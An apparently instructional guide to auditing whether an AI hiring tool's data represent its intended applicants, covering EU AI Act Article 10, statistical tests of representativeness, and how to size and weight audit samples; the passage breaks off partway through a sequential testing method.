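Analysts can often use data collected for coverage to estimate figures for the whole population by weighting each group. If groups A, B and C make up 50%, 25% and 25% of a dataset but 60%, 30% and 10% of applicants, the analyst can count each person from A or B as 1.2 people and each person from C as 0.4. One American health survey included extra Black and Hispanic people and young adults, and its analysts then weighted the answers to match the national population. Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing altogether.

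### When results exist only for the people chosen

Outcome data cover only the people an employer hired or a bank lent to, so they describe a different population from the one the system will assess. Employers and banks often chose those people for reasons nobody recorded.

Suppose the employer's last 1,000 applicants matched the intended population exactly, and it hired 66 people from group A, 20 from B and 4 from C. Group C would make up 10% of a dataset of applications but about 4% of a dataset of job performance, which covers only the people hired.

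Weighting the four people from C more heavily would correct the group's share of the data, but not for how those four were selected. They may have had better qualifications than the other 96, or made a better impression at interview. If three of the four did well, the share of all 100 who would have done well could be anywhere from 3% (if none of the other 96 would have) to 99% (if all of them would have). Larger groups have the same problem. If 50 of the 66 people from group A did well, the possible range for all 600 is 8% to 97%. Anyone who reports a narrower range is assuming something about the people the employer rejected, and the auditor should ask what.

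The best remedy is probably to collect some of the missing results. The employer could interview a small random sample of the people the tool screens out, and a bank could make small loans to some applicants just below its cut-off. This costs money, and interviews still don't show how people would do the job. Another option is to use a result that exists for every applicant, such as the score on a short work test, although a test may measure something different from job performance. If neither is practical, the provider should state that its outcome data represent the people hired, not all applicants.

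### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. Under Article 10(3), the data used for training, validation (choosing between versions of a model) and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under Article 10(4), the data must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is intended to be used, as far as its purpose requires. If a provider trained a tool for applicants in Dublin on American CVs, it would have to consider whether those CVs were suitable.

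The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". This is stricter than the law because it omits the law's qualifications. The page notes that its summaries are not binding.

The article doesn't specify how representative the data must be, which characteristics count or where the reference figures should come from. It also doesn't specify whether to use mirroring or coverage, and a provider could defend either as having suitable statistical properties. A provider may meet the requirements through a combination of datasets. If the training data included group C but the test data did not, the combination might look adequate, yet nobody could measure how the tool performed for group C. An auditor should therefore check the test data separately.

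Much of the detail will come from technical standards. The draft European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). It is meant to provide metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the scope published on StandICT.eu's page *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. For the screening tool, these would presumably cover whether the data match the applicants, whether the inputs relate to the job, whether records or values are missing, and whether the labels are right.

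The scope gives no formulas or thresholds, and the drafts are confidential. But Davenport (2025) listed the chapters of a June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The chapters covered raw data and labels separately, as well as the maintenance and retirement of datasets and the independence of test data from training data. Independence matters in hiring because the same person may apply twice with a slightly different CV and could end up in both the training and test data.

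The dataset standard may not specify how representative data must be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the related standard on accuracy to focus on procedure and leave the difficult value judgements to providers. If the dataset standard does the same, providers will still need to record their choices and reasons.

### A template for the population statement

The entries below are for the employer's use of the screening tool.

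| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose which applications a recruiter reads |
| People | Everyone who submits an application, counted once for each job |
| Place and period | Dublin sites, January to December 2027 |
| Jobs | All twenty types, with group shares for each |
| Channel | Careers page and two named job boards |
| Exclusions | People referred by employees, who bypass the tool |
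| Reference distribution | 60% A, 30% B, 10% C, from the 2026 applicant records |
| Known errors in it | Group C is 12% of qualified residents, so some may be put off applying |
| Meaning of "representative" | Training data: at least 500 applications from each group. Overall test figures: weighted to match applicants |
| Outcome data | Job performance, known only for people hired |
| Review | At the end of 2027, or earlier if the jobs or channels change |

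## Testing whether a dataset matches the intended population

Once the auditor has a population statement and reference figures, they can check the provider's data against them. Suppose the provider supplies 2,000 old applications, of which 1,320 come from group A, 540 from B and 140 from C. If the dataset matched the intended population, it would have about 1,200, 600 and 200. Group C's share is 7% instead of 10%, so the dataset has 30% fewer applications from that group than expected.

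Most of the tests below check whether a dataset mirrors the population. If the provider has included extra people from a small group to improve coverage, the data will fail these tests, and the auditor should count the cases in each group instead.

### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test compares the number of records in each category with the number expected:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

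| Group | Observed | Expected | Difference | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,320 | 1,200 | +120 | 12 |
| B | 540 | 600 | −60 | 6 |
| C | 140 | 200 | −60 | 18 |

Groups B and C are both 60 applications short, but C contributes three times as much because 60 is a larger part of 200 than of 600. The contributions add up to 36. To turn this total into a p-value, the auditor needs the degrees of freedom, the number of shares that can vary independently. Here it is 2, because the shares of A and B determine the share of C. The p-value is about 0.00000002, so random draws from the intended population would almost never produce a mismatch this large.

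Now suppose the provider supplies only 100 applications with the same shares (66, 27 and 7). The statistic falls to 1.8 and the p-value rises to about 0.41. Group C is as under-represented as before, but a careless auditor would pass the data.

With 200,000 applications, the opposite happens. If 121,000 come from A, 59,400 from B and 19,600 from C, group A is overrepresented by half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would care about. Yet the statistic is about 22.3 and the p-value about 0.00001.

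A p-value alone can't certify a dataset. A high p-value may only mean that there are too few records to reveal a difference, so a provider could improve its result by handing over less data. Liu and Gandy (2026) argue in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that failing to find a difference doesn't guarantee that none exists, and that with enough data this kind of test will eventually find one, since no real dataset matches its reference exactly.

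The auditor doesn't always need a significance test. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* covered 894 medical articles, many of which used such tests to check whether treated and untreated patients were alike. It objects that these tests are about the wider populations the samples came from, while the researchers needed to know about the patients in their studies. Similarly, if the auditor has reliable group labels for all 2,000 applications and trusts the reference figures, group C's share of the data is 7%, and the auditor only has to decide whether that is close enough to 10%. A test becomes useful when the auditor has checked only a sample of a larger dataset, when the reference figures come from a survey, or when the provider will keep collecting data the same way.

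### Measuring the size of the mismatch

An effect size measures how large a mismatch is, regardless of the number of records. A common one for the chi-squared test is Cramér's V, which here is √(χ²/n), where n is the number of records. It is 0.13 for both the 2,000 applications and the 100 with the same shares, and 0.01 for the 200,000.

Banks often use the population stability index to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. Its input is the share of records in each category, and its output is a number from zero upwards:

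PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a category's share of the dataset and qᵢ its share of the reference. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 shows no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more shows a substantial change. The value for the 2,000 applications is 0.02.

This rule works poorly for protected groups. If group C's share fell from 10% to 3%, with A and B growing in proportion, the index would be about 0.09, which the rule still classes as "no substantial change". If C disappeared, the index would be infinite. The thresholds also stay the same regardless of the number of records and categories, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out. For a variable with ten equal categories and only 100 records, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time.

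Other rules of thumb lead to different conclusions about the same 2,000 applications. An aviation study discussed below treats a V between 0.1 and 0.2 as good. Du Pisanie and colleagues instead suggest using a weighted average of effect sizes and counting anything above 0.1 as a practically significant difference. These data score 0.103. Group C contributes only about a tenth of that score, because larger groups get more weight.

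For a bias audit, the most useful summary is probably the largest relative gap, max |pᵢ − qᵢ|/qᵢ, which here is 30%, for group C. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that this measure is very sensitive to small changes in small groups. That is a drawback for a bank with many minor categories, but small groups are often the ones a bias auditor most needs to watch.

### Showing that a dataset is close enough

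An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor assumes that the dataset differs from the population by at least a chosen tolerance, and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough. A dataset that is too small therefore fails the test.

The simplest version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a share that is too high and one to rule out one that is too low. If both use the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. Suppose the auditor allows three percentage points either way for groups A and B, and two for C. Group C's interval must then lie between 8% and 12%.

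| Records and shares (A/B/C) | Chi-squared p-value | 90% interval for C | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (60/30/10) | 1.00 | 5.1% to 14.9% | Not shown |
| 2,000 (66/27/7) | 0.00000002 | 6.1% to 7.9% | No |
| 2,000 (61/29.5/9.5) | 0.61 | 8.4% to 10.6% | Yes |
| 200,000 (60.5/29.7/9.8) | 0.00001 | 9.7% to 9.9% | Yes |

Groups A and B also fall within their tolerances in the last two rows. The 100 applications match the population exactly, but they are too few to show that their source matches it too.

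Two one-sided tests often have too little power to confirm equivalence when it exists. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (Bastian, Dette and Koletzko, 2023) offers an alternative that tests all the shares at once and allows for uncertainty in the reference. The auditor picks one measure of distance, such as the largest gap in any group's share, and calculates it for the real data. A computer then finds the pair of populations that best fits the data among those whose distance equals the tolerance, and simulates many datasets from that pair. If the distance in the real data is smaller than about 95% of the simulated distances, the auditor can conclude that the true distance is within the tolerance.

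Uncertainty in the reference can change whether a dataset passes. If the 60% figure for group A came from a random sample of 1,000 applicants, the 90% interval for the gap in the table's third row would run from about −2 to +4 points, and the dataset would no longer pass.

The tolerance is a matter of judgement, and should be tighter when errors would do more harm or when the variable strongly influences the outcome. Liu and Gandy describe a way to derive it from the data, as the smallest difference that gives the test a chosen power. This seems backwards for an audit, because a provider with less data would get a looser tolerance.

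### Comparing ages, years and other numbers

Experience, age and test scores need different measures. The standardised difference compares two averages in units of their typical spread:

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The inputs are the mean and standard deviation (s) of a variable in the dataset and in the reference. If average experience is six years in the dataset and five in the reference, and both standard deviations are four years, d is 0.25. Researchers often treat values below 0.1 as negligible. *Comparison of patient, hospitalization and center characteristics* used this threshold to compare the hospitals in two research networks with all the centres in France that treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. But Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, notes there is no consensus on the threshold.

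A standardised difference can miss large differences in the shape of two distributions. If everyone in the dataset has five years of experience, while half the population has none and half has ten, the averages are equal and d is zero.

The 0.1 cutoff is also unreliable in small samples. By Austin's formula, two samples of 100 from the same population will differ by less than 0.28 about 95% of the time, but by more than 0.1 almost half the time. In *Evaluating large-scale propensity score adjustment when sample size is small*, a rule that no variable may exceed 0.1 was never met when sites had 4,000 records or fewer. The paper instead counts only the variables that exceed 0.1 by a statistically significant amount. This reduces false alarms, but it again lets a small dataset pass for lack of evidence.

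The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. Its inputs are the values of one variable in the dataset and in the reference. For every value x, F(x) is the share of people at or below x, and the statistic is the largest gap:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 45% of applicants in the dataset and 30% in the population have less than three years' experience, and the gap is no wider at any other level of experience, D is 0.15. The test also produces a p-value, which, like other p-values, can be very small for a trivial difference when the sample is large. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, 100,000 customers who were 50.5% male failed a test against a reference of 50%, with a p-value of 0.15%. The test is also unsuitable for unordered categories such as job boards, because the result would depend on the order in which they were listed.

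D doesn't reflect how far apart the values are. Suppose the dataset matches the population except that 15% of its applicants have two years of experience where they should have four. D is 0.15, and it would still be 0.15 if they should have had twenty. The Wasserstein distance does distinguish these cases. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move people's values to turn one distribution into the other. For a single variable it is the area between the two curves:

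W = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx

The inputs are the same as before, and the output is in the variable's own units, so the distance is 0.3 years in the first case and 2.7 years in the second. There is no standard threshold, and a few extreme values can dominate the result. If a typing error gave 1% of applicants an extra 50 years of experience, it could add half a year to the distance.

### When every variable matches but the combinations don't

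Suppose women make up half of the intended population and half of group C. The provider's new dataset of 2,000 people includes 200 from group C and 1,000 women, so both counts match their shares of the intended population.

| | Women expected | Women in data | Men expected | Men in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 100 | 10 | 100 | 190 |
| Groups A and B | 900 | 990 | 900 | 810 |

Separate tests of group and sex would show no mismatch, even though 90% of the expected women from group C are missing. A chi-squared test on the four combinations of group and sex would give a statistic of 180.

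Auditors can't test every combination of characteristics. Three groups, two sexes, five age bands and twenty types of job make 600 cells, or about three applications per cell in a dataset of 2,000. The chi-squared test conventionally requires an expected count of at least five in each. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. With forty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% even if the data match the population. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each is run at the 0.125% level. The auditor can test the few combinations already chosen as important for the tool, and use a test on whole records to look for others.

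One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The auditor converts each record into numbers and chooses a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two records. A common one gives 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. The calculation is:

MMD² = average similarity within the dataset + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between them

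If these averages are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.35, MMD² is 0.06. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the records between the two sets many times and counts how often MMD² is at least 0.06. The calculation becomes slow for large datasets, and the test loses power when each record contains many variables. The result also depends on the kernel. A value of 0.06 has no everyday meaning and doesn't show which variable is responsible for the difference. Liu and Gandy have developed equivalence versions of the test. The version that relied on a normal approximation could certify too many mismatched datasets when the tolerance was small. A version that used repeated resampling avoided this problem but had less power.

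The classifier test is easier to interpret. It checks whether a model can learn to tell the dataset from the reference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of records from both, and label each record with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a model to predict the source.
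4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the result expected from guessing.

The test takes two sets of whole records and measures how accurately a model can tell which set a record came from. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)) for n test records. For 2,000 test records that is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52% is significant. The auditor can then see which inputs the model used and read the applications it most confidently placed in one set, which might be from women in group C.

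This test needs plenty of data because the records used for training can't also be used for testing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes it as unsuitable for small datasets for that reason. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the model's true accuracy is 55%, the test detects the difference almost every time with 2,000 test records, but only about 41% of the time with 200.

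Accuracy is also a poor measure of how serious a difference is. If group C were absent from the dataset, the best possible model that saw only each person's group would be right just 55% of the time, because 90% of the population belongs to the other groups. But if the dataset's CVs were all PDFs and the reference CVs were all Word files, a model could reach 100% by recognising the format. The auditor therefore has to examine what the model learned as well as its accuracy.

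### Images and text

Photographs don't come with labels for age or skin type, so someone has to add them before the auditor can compare each group's share of the dataset with its share of the population. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) describes a method that needs 100 to 1,000 manual annotations. A neural network learns from these to label skin type in the remaining images, and an existing model estimates gender and age.

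They tested the method on 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs from the celebrity collection CelebA. Three people had labelled all the images by hand, so the results could be checked. For each age band or skin type, the method runs a chi-squared test, a test of averages and a test based on the Wasserstein distance, then takes the majority result. In the generated faces, none of gender, age and skin type matched the reference figures. In CelebA, the only age range they reported as matching was 40 to 59. The mix of age and gender was also skewed in CelebA, where 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men.

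The network classified skin type with 76% accuracy on the generated faces and no more than 65% on CelebA. To allow for these errors, the method replaces a random share of the labels, equal to the error rate, with labels drawn from the expected distribution. With an error rate of 24%, a gap of ten percentage points would shrink to about 7.6. When the researchers compared the datasets with their reference figures, the correction raised the number of passes from 6 to 20 out of 135.

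This makes the method lenient. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to pass data too readily when comparing men with women, and say they didn't want false alarms to discourage users. An auditor certifying a dataset should prefer false alarms to passing unrepresentative data. The majority vote adds less protection than it seems to, because all three tests use the same labels. For skin type, the reference was the world's population, which would be the wrong comparison for a system meant for use in Dublin.

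Another approach uses no labels and compares a model's outputs on different datasets. In *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance*, Cieslak and Chawla (2007) compared a model's predicted probabilities on old and new data, then tested each input variable to find which had changed. In *Failing Loudly*, an influential study, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such methods on images. They altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one category, and recorded how often each method detected the change.

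The best method ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probabilities that an existing image classifier gave to each category, with a Bonferroni correction. Its average detection rate across all the changes was 47% with 100 images and 79% with 10,000, compared with 21% and 67% for the classifier test. Removing examples of one category, the change closest to under-representing a group, was among the hardest to detect. The best method detected it 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

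Rabanser and colleagues also tried to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. They took the images that a classifier most confidently identified as new, obtained correct labels for them, and checked whether the original model still classified them correctly. They found a real but harmless difference in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training data leaned slightly further right than those in the test data.

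The same methods work on CVs once software has converted the text into numbers. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used the classifier test to distinguish machine-learning papers on different topics. The auditor could compare the screening tool's scores on the provider's dataset with its scores on a random sample of recent applications. A clear difference would be a reason to investigate, but similar scores wouldn't prove that the applicants were similar, since a model can give very different people the same score.

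### Testing against prescribed operating conditions

Aviation developers face a similar problem, because the European regulator expects them to show that their data represent the conditions in which a system will operate. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tests data from simulated encounters between aircraft, with 1.97 million rows for each of two systems. It sets a target distribution for each variable, which should come from real-world data if possible, or else from simulations, then physics-based assumptions, and finally expert opinion.

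The chi-squared test was useless at this scale. It rejected the time until the aircraft would be closest, even though that variable matched its target almost perfectly, with a V of 0.0013. The researchers therefore used V together with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), where qᵢ is the target share and pᵢ the share in the data. The divergence rises sharply when the data are missing something that the target includes.

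The two measures gave conflicting results for relative altitude. V was 0.17, which the researchers rate as good, but the divergence was 1.04, which they rate as a fail. The data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled about 90 of the 100 intervals they had divided it into. But most of the encounters were within 500 feet, while the target spread them out to 2,800 feet. The researchers concluded that every interval should contain at least one record before anyone interprets the other measures, and that both measures should then be within tolerance.

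Checking for empty categories first would suit a hiring audit well, though one record per category is far too few. The study also shows how much the test result depends on the reference. The altitude target was an expert assumption that Stefani and colleagues accept was probably too broad, so the target may partly explain the mismatch. They tested each variable separately rather than the full joint distribution, so their representativeness test could fail to detect a gap like the absence of women from group C.

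### Choosing a test

| What the auditor wants to compare | Test | What to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares, with labels for every record and firm reference figures | Direct comparison | Each group's shortfall beside the tolerance | Misses combinations nobody counted |
| Group shares, from a sample | Equivalence test | 90% intervals beside the tolerance | Needs many records |
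| Group shares, to see if chance explains a gap | Chi-squared test | p-value and Cramér's V | p-value depends on the number of records |
| Group shares over time | Population stability index | Index and the shares themselves | Can hide the loss of a small group |
| Averages of many variables | Standardised difference | Value for each variable | Ignores shape; noisy in small samples |
| One ordered variable | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Largest gap and where it occurs | Ignores how far values have moved |
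| One variable for which distance matters | Wasserstein distance | Distance in the variable's units | Sensitive to extreme values |
| Whole records, in moderate numbers | Maximum mean discrepancy | p-value and the kernel | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Whole records, in large numbers | Classifier test | Accuracy and the inputs it relied on | May pick up trivial differences |

### What to do after a failed test

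The auditor should first find out why the data failed the test. The reference may be wrong, or the way a variable is measured may have changed. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on everyone for marketing purposes. Every customer's record then shows an extra enquiry, although nobody has become a riskier borrower. A software update that counts internships as work experience could have a similar effect on CVs. The auditor may correct the reference if they record the reason, but not if the only reason is that the data failed.

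If the data are unrepresentative, the provider can collect more. To match the population while keeping all 1,320 applications from group A, it needs 2,200 in total, so it must add 120 from B and 80 from C. These must come from the intended population, because 80 CVs from another country would correct group C's share but might differ in language, layout and qualifications. The compliance checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes a question about how providers who combine datasets handle differences in quality, structure and sampling.

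Deleting records is quicker but wastes data. To match group C's 140 applications, the provider would have to discard 480 from A and 120 from B, and it would have no more information about C than before. A smaller dataset is also more likely to pass a significance test because the test has less power.

The provider can instead reweight the data by dividing each group's expected share by its actual share. Each application from A then counts as 0.91, each from B as 1.11 and each from C as 1.43. This works well for overall test results, which can depend heavily on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes two testers who check the same image recogniser, one with 100 dogs and 900 cats and the other with 900 dogs and 100 cats. If it recognised 95% of dogs and 55% of cats, they would report accuracies of 59% and 91%. Weighting both results by the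 true mix would give the testers the same accuracy.

But weights add no new people. If the dataset had only ten applications from group C, each would count as twenty, and one unusual CV could noticeably change the results. Weights based on single variables also can't correct the share of a combination, such as women from group C. In the example of the missing women, each group and each sex had the right share, so every weight would be 1 and nothing would change. The provider would have to weight by group and sex together, so that each of the ten women from group C counted as ten.

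If the provider can't collect enough data or sensibly reweight what it has, it can narrow the intended use. For example, if the data contain almost no applications for driving jobs, the provider can exclude those jobs, and the employer can send driving applications straight to a recruiter. The restriction has to work in practice, so it is better for the software to refuse to process such applications than for a manual only to advise against it. The provider can narrow the use by job, place or language, but it can't reasonably declare the tool "not for group C", because people from group C will still apply and treating them differently could itself be discriminatory.

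If the provider narrows the system's use, or later widens it, the intended population changes, so the auditor needs new reference figures and has to repeat the tests. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), which examines skin cancer detection, argues that even a dataset that perfectly matches one population gives no indication of how a model will perform in another.

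## Drawing the audit sample and deciding its size

The audit sample is the set of cases on which the auditor measures the tool's behaviour. The auditor doesn't need a sample if the employer's log holds every decision and every applicant's group, because the auditor can then count the passes for everyone. Sampling matters when each case takes effort or money to examine, for example because a recruiter has to judge whether a rejected applicant was suitable, or because the provider charges for each query.

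Suppose the tool has scored 20,000 applications over a year, with 12,000 from group A, 6,000 from group B and 2,000 from group C. The auditor can examine only a fraction of them.

### Ways to draw the sample

In a simple random sample, every application has the same chance of selection. The auditor can then estimate any rate in the whole log with a known margin of error. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) gives the usual 95% formula:

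margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here p is the rate, n the number of cases in the sample and N the number in the log. If the tool passes about half of applicants, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of 3 percentage points. The last factor reduces the margin when the sample includes much of the log. An auditor who wants to predict how the tool will treat next year's applicants should leave that factor out, because even the complete log is only a sample of what the tool will do. But this design would include only about 100 people from group C, so the margin for their pass rate would be nearly 10 points.

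In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the log into groups and draws at random within each. *Governance by Evidence* used this design to check how accurately software had classified 19,405 research publications. People reviewed 1,000 of them, drawn from two source databases in proportion to each database's size. Proportional draws prevent a group from being over- or underrepresented by chance, but they would still yield only 100 people from group C. The auditor can instead oversample C by drawing a larger share of its applications than of other groups' applications. This allows firmer conclusions about C, but the auditor then needs to weight the results to describe all applicants.

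Cluster sampling selects groups of cases at random, then examines cases within each group. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how statisticians for the US health survey NHANES first pick counties or groups of neighbouring counties, then sample people within them in later stages. An auditor could pick 20 of the employer's job adverts at random and examine 50 applications for each, which saves effort if a different manager holds the records for each job. The conclusions extend to all the adverts, but they are less precise than those from 1,000 independently sampled applications because people who apply for the same job tend to get similar results. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures this loss of precision, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same cluster.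 If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, and the 1,000 applications give about as much precision as 290 independent ones.

Auditors of language models can sample a single cluster without noticing if they use only one prompt template. *BiAxisBias* (2026) describes three ways to allocate 200 responses across a pool of 72,000 combinations of prompt template and statement. The auditor can put 200 statements through one template, pick 200 combinations at random from the pool, or spread the 200 across 18 testing conditions. With only one template, the auditor can't tell how much the result depends on the template's wording.

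A convenience sample consists of cases that are easy to get, such as CVs from volunteers or a public dataset. It can show that a fault exists but not how common the fault is among applicants, and no formula gives its margin of error. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) advise auditors who can't sample the intended population to state their conclusions in terms of the population they did sample.

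### How many people a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Auditors commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

Suppose the auditor draws n people from each of two groups with true pass rates p₁ and p₂. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured gap, is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

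The test reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To raise the probability to 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives:

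n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Pass rates | People needed per group | Simple random sample expected to include that many from group C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 3,850 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 15,600 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 32,000 |

In both the first and last rows, the lower rate is four-fifths of the higher one. But detecting the difference takes about eight times as many people when the tool passes few applicants, because the gap is then only two percentage points.

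The auditor has to assume a gap before seeing any results. Singh and colleagues suggest basing it on prior knowledge of the model. For an audit, it is usually safer to use the smallest gap that would matter, because a sample planned for a large gap may miss a smaller but still harmful one. The auditor may also want to show that the gap exceeds some tolerance, not just zero, in which case the formula uses the assumed gap minus the tolerance. To show that a true gap of 10 points is larger than 5, the auditor needs about 1,540 people per group instead of 385. Showing that a gap is smaller than 5 points requires an equivalence test, which takes about 1,700 people per group even if both true rates are exactly 50%.

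Comparing error rates takes a larger sample than comparing selection rates, because only some of the people sampled count towards an error rate. Suppose an auditor wants to compare how often the tool passes suitable applicants, and expects 70% in one group and 60% in another. The formula gives 353 suitable people per group, so if a third of applicants are suitable, the auditor must examine about 1,060 applications from each group. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that predicted high incomes from US census data. An auditor would need 855 people in total to detect a 9-point gap between Black and white people's rates of positive predictions, but 1,379 to detect a larger gap, of 11 points, in how often the model correctly identified people who had high incomes.

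Extra cases may also help more than deeper access to the system when estimating a gap between groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. They trained neural networks to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries, with varying access to the classifier's internals. More queries and larger estimating networks improved the estimates more than extra access did. The classifiers were simple and the data artificial, so this result may not hold for a large commercial system. Access mattered more when the task was to detect a developer who had reported false outputs.

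### Oversampling a small group and weighting the results

A simple random sample of 3,850 would include about 385 people from group C and about 2,310 from group A, but this is a larger sample than the comparison needs. The large number from A makes the estimate of A's rate very precise, so a simple random sample of about 2,200 would give 80% power to detect a difference between 50% in A and 40% in C.

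Oversampling requires an even smaller sample. The auditor can draw 400 people from each of groups A, B and C, or 1,200 in total. If the tool passes 200 people from A, 180 from B and 160 from C, the pass rates are 50%, 45% and 40%, and the auditor can compare them directly.

The overall pass rate has to be weighted, because group C makes up a third of the sample but only a tenth of applicants. The unweighted rate is 540 out of 1,200, or 45%. Each person sampled from A represents 30 people in the log, each from B represents 15 and each from C represents 5. The weighted rate is therefore (200 × 30 + 180 × 15 + 160 × 5) / 20,000, or 47.5%.

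The weights reduce the precision of this overall figure. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. Here, the 1,200 people give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 870, and the margin of error rises from 2.8 to 3.3 points. This small loss of precision is justified by the usable result on group C.

The best way to divide a sample between groups depends on whether the audit is estimating an overall average or comparing the groups. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing AI benchmarks, assigns more cases to groups that make up a larger share of the total and vary more. That suits an overall average, but for the screening tool it would put most of the sample back into group A. To compare two groups, Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the sample in proportion to each group's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p))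 for a rate p. For rates of 50% and 40%, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.49, so equal numbers are nearly ideal. The auditor can estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot, but should fix the division before seeing the final results.

Very unequal weights can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In a sample of 400 people, if 390 have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 40, the effective sample size is 38. This can happen when the auditor concentrates on borderline scores and takes only a few cases from elsewhere. To address this, *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) divides by the sum of the weights actually drawn instead of the known population size, which reduces random variation but introduces a slight bias.

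Weighting can also change whether a model passes an audit. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited a language model that classified people as employed or not. Without weights, the gap between men's and women's error rates was 0.0515, just above the tolerance of 0.05. With the survey's weights, the model passed. The decision whether to weight therefore belongs in the audit plan.

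### Several records from one person

The formulas above assume that records are independent, but an applicant who applies for three jobs with nearly the same CV will probably get three similar scores. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.8, the design effect is 2.6, and 1,200 applications from 400 people give about as much information as 460 independent ones. An auditor who treats all 1,200 as independent will report intervals that are too narrow.

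Medical records have the same problem, because one patient can have several hospital stays. Zhang and Chu also audited models that predict hospital readmission, and checked those results with tests that grouped the stays by patient. The simplest remedy is to sample people and keep one randomly chosen application from each. An auditor who wants to use all the applications can estimate the margin of error by resampling people, each with all their applications, instead of resampling single applications.

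### Testing repeatedly as data arrive

Providers update their tools and the mix of applicants changes, so an auditor may want to test every month and raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary significance tests produce too many false alarms when used this way. If the auditor runs a test at the 5% level ten times as the data accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly flagging an even-handed tool is about 19%, and with enough tests it becomes almost certain.

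One remedy is a version of the Bonferroni correction that runs the first test at the 2.5% level, the second at 1.25% and so on. But the later tests then demand very strong evidence. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a method that lets the auditor check after every case:

1. Start with an imaginary £1.
2. Choose a stake between −1 and 1, using only the results so far.
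3. Observe one random applicant from each of two groups, scoring a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0.
4. Multiply the money by 1 + stake × (first group's result − second group's result).
5. Report a disparity if the money reaches £20. Otherwise return to step 2.

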